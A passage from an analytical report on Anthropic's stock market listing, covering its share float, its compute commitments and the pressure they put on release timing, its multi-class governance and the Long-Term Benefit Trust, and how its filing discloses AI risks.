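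Few of Anthropic's shares are available to trade, which can make the price swings larger. Public investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, about 6% of the fully diluted total. More will reach the market when employees and early investors become free to sell, and Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, thinks the added supply could decide whether the price holds. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares regardless of their price or the company's accounts.

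A high share price dilutes existing owners less when Anthropic sells new shares, although the company receives nothing when investors trade existing shares with each other. To raise $100 billion at $121 a share, Anthropic would have to issue about 830 million new shares, or 4.6% of the current total. At $73.85, it would have to issue 1.35 billion, or 7.5%. The price therefore affects how long Anthropic could keep paying for compute if revenue fell short.

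The valuation is a much poorer guide to how likely such a shortfall is. Suppose investors believe that Anthropic has a 40% chance of being worth $5 trillion and a 60% chance of being worth nothing. They could reasonably value it at $2 trillion today, even though they think it will probably fail. A shareholder may accept those odds for the possible gain, but a landlord with a 20-year lease would get no extra rent if Anthropic did well and would have to find another tenant if it failed.

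## Financial pressure and the company's safety mission

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, which could sometimes mean releasing a model late or not at all. Its compute contracts make holding back a model more expensive, because most of the payments are due whether or not it has a new model to sell.

So far the company has had enough money to wait. Its founders can also outvote impatient shareholders, but the company must still pay its suppliers and compete with rivals. Outsiders have few ways to slow the founders down.

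### How fixed payments could speed up releases

The argument that the commitments push Anthropic to release models sooner runs as follows:

1. Anthropic has to pay for most of its compute whether or not it uses it.
2. It can keep paying from revenue only if revenue grows several times over.
3. Revenue grows mainly when Anthropic releases better models.
4. Each month of delay therefore costs money, and customers may leave in the meantime.
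5. The people who decide when to release a model take that cost into account.
6. Anthropic therefore releases some models earlier, and after less testing, than it would without the commitments.

Fixed payments matter because they reduce what a company saves by waiting:

cost of a delay = revenue lost − costs avoided

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion of extra revenue a month and need $600 million of compute. The table shows what a three-month delay would cost.

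| | Compute the company can cancel | Compute it must pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Compute costs avoided | $1.8 billion | none |
| Cost of the delay | $1.2 billion | $3.0 billion |

The same delay costs two and a half times as much under a fixed contract, but the company could use the idle chips to test the delayed model more thoroughly at no extra cost. Fixed contracts therefore make safety work cheaper when the company has chips to spare. Anthropic had no spare capacity in the summer of 2026, when it was renting extra compute at high prices.

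Models less than six months old bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue, which is good evidence that revenue depends on new models. Anthropic has large reserves, so its need for growth is less urgent than it sounds. How much weight its managers give to money when they set a release date is hardest to know. Competition would push them to hurry even without long contracts, so the compute commitments add to existing pressure.

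### The launch of Opus 5.5

Reuters noted that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 only days before the leak even though Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace of releases, which seems to fit the argument.

Anthropic did not need that launch to pay its compute bill. At the end of September, it held almost twice what it owed under its commitments for the following twelve months, so it could have made those payments without earning anything.

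Competition and the coming share sale are more likely financial motives. Growth had slowed, rival models were improving, and Anthropic was about to meet investors. Sales then picked up in October, in time for the company to report a higher run rate before the listing. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a launch date does not show whether Anthropic cut testing short. Better evidence would be how long the company tested Opus 5.5 compared with earlier models, and whether any staff asked for more time.

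The launch was not necessarily hypocritical either. According to Mowshowitz, the public S-1 makes clear that Anthropic will not act alone on "Pacing the Frontier", a proposal for slowing down. It is willing to accept "embedded evaluators", presumably outside experts who test models from inside the company, but wants the rest of the proposal to apply to the whole industry. Amodei can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first, but then his wish has little effect on when the next version of Claude comes out.

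### The reply that revenue pays for safety

Defenders of Anthropic's strategy reply that a successful company can do more for safety than a cautious one that falls behind. It can pay for research on the most capable models, which outsiders can rarely study in full, and governments are more likely to listen to it. On 29 September, Amodei was at the White House with President Trump and other AI executives. A company as small as Anthropic was in 2023 would probably not have been invited.

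Each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each owns about 240 million shares, so the pledges are worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at that price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

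These gifts make it less likely that the founders would rush a release to enrich themselves. But the gifts also give people with no interest in personal wealth a reason to care about the share price, because a fall would leave less money for their causes.

A bigger problem is that the reply could justify almost any release, since every successful model brings in money and influence. The reply would be more convincing if Anthropic showed that its spending on safety research was growing along with its revenue. Its reported research and development costs do not show this, because they include the cost of training new models.

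### The public benefit corporation and its share classes

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its public purpose. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would become the most valuable public benefit corporation. This legal form lets directors decide how much profit to give up for safety. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, members of the public cannot sue directors for getting the balance wrong.

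Who chooses the directors therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic divides that power, and most other votes, among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, founders and others | one per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | yes |
| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires it | yes |
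| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | no |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects a majority of the directors | no |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | no |

Class F is a single share. Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock, and a founder can keep a say in its vote even after giving away 98% of their other shares. The founders lose this control if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share.

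Anthropic created the founders' extra votes to help protect its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. The arrangements have no particular connection with safety, since founders can use their votes to protect a reckless plan as well as a cautious one.

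The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the more unusual part. It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it appoints four of the company's seven directors. Lichtenberg names the four trustees in office at the time of the public filing:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
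- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of its four members is known mainly for work on AI safety. But their most important task is to choose directors, and experience running institutions helps with that.

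The founders helped select the first trustees, and trustees now elect their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

### Who can overrule whom

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would have to act through the board:

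1. The trustees could advise the directors to stop the release.
2. The four directors they appoint could outvote the other three and give management instructions, or replace the chief executive.
3. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and appoint others.
4. The founders and employees could respond by voting together to overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz.

The trust has broad formal powers, but the founders and employees may make the final decision if they agree. Employees' valuable shares would give them a financial reason to support a profitable release. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

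Investors may once have had a similar power. In June, before the new share structure existed, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that found a supermajority of investors could end the trust. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter and concluded in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that any such rule must be in the trust's own agreement, which is not public.

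The trust's appointees first became a majority of the board in April 2026, according to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston. By early October they had lost that majority, because one of the trust's four seats was empty and it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so until the trust filled the seat, Amodei could have settled a dispute between its directors and the other three.

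It is also unclear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board. OpenAI has a more specific rule, which lets a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards.

But OpenAI's history shows that such powers can fail. Its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety. Even so, Anthropic's trustees would have to expect similar resistance if they acted against a popular chief executive shortly before a profitable launch.

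### What ordinary shareholders can do

Public investors have very little formal power. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. As a "controlled company", it can opt out of some Nasdaq rules, including the one that requires most directors to be independent.

The one exception is when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A shares. If 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes would too, and the proposal would pass.

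Delaware law also lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance competing interests, if together they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. The shareholders would probably struggle to win, because courts generally accept a decision that informed directors made without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

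Shareholders can sell their shares more easily than they can outvote managers, and selling can influence even managers who cannot lose a vote. It can lower the share price, which makes raising money more expensive and employees' stock-based pay less attractive. Suppliers and lenders also have influence without votes, because their contracts bind Anthropic no matter who sits on its board.

### What Anthropic says about danger

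Anthropic devotes 69,800 words of its filing, about 30% of the total, to risks (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). These include AI agents that go out of control, job losses, the concentration of power in a few companies, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other risk factors concern insurance and a political backlash against AI, which could lead to stricter laws or fewer data centres.

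Insurance matters more than it may seem, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would pay. Suppose an uninsured company worth $2 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but shareholders can lose no more than the company's $2 trillion value, so their expected loss is only $20 billion. Other people bear the remaining $80 billion.

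A prospectus can describe the shareholders' $20 billion accurately and still leave out most of the harm. The example also shows why shareholders might accept a release that would do society more harm than good, even if the company had no compute bills.

### Slowing down, and using AI to improve AI

Anthropic's preference for an industry-wide slowdown makes commercial sense. If it paused alone, customers could move to OpenAI, and the world would still face the risks from OpenAI's models. No developer would lose customers to another if they all paused.

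Anthropic would still owe its compute payments during such a pause, but it could afford a short one. If its revenue stayed at October's run rate of $81 billion for a year, it would fall about $21 billion short of covering the roughly $71 billion due under its commitments and about $31 billion in other operating costs at the third quarter's pace. Adding a full year of payments to xAI could bring the shortfall to $58 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the roughly $250 billion Anthropic has after the listing. A pause would be much harder to afford from late 2027, when the scheduled payments rise to an average of $117 billion a year.

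Anthropic's plan to use AI to improve AI could conflict with its safety mission. If AI systems do more of the research, people may have less time to understand each new model before the next one arrives.

Anthropic warned in its first amended S-1 on 2 November that it may "imminently" reach what its Responsible Scaling Policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. The policy is the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and reaching this point would trigger additional rules. The governance structure stayed the same.

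The same progress would therefore be both a commercial success and a reason for more caution. The warning is based on Anthropic's own estimates, and a company that needs faster research to compete has an incentive to interpret the threshold in its own favor. Shortly before the most important share sale in its history, Anthropic nevertheless disclosed that the threshold was close. This is modest evidence of good faith, although investors may have read the warning as good news about the technology.

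### Whether the filing plays down the danger

Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He writes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats getting AI systems to behave as intended like an ordinary technical problem. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

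Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, thinks Anthropic describes the risks to investors with "unusual zeal" but counts harm to other people only when it could become a cost to the company. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks. Its examples include a doctor in Poland who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm, and a content moderator in Kenya whose job was to label traumatic material. He found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

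A prospectus exists to tell investors how they could lose money, so it shouldn't be expected to cover every harm to society. Chakravorti largely accepts this, which is why he proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement".

It is a weaker answer to Mowshowitz, because a catastrophe that killed large numbers of people would ruin shareholders too. If Anthropic's leaders consider one reasonably likely, investors would want to know. But lawyers rarely put probabilities in risk factors, and Anthropic has a reason to choose its words carefully, since it warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

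Being more open about the costs it will accept for safety would also have protected Anthropic from shareholder complaints if it later held back a profitable model.

Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti writes that the company's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. A list of any releases it has delayed for safety reasons, with the length and estimated cost of each delay, would give both investors and the public a result they could use.
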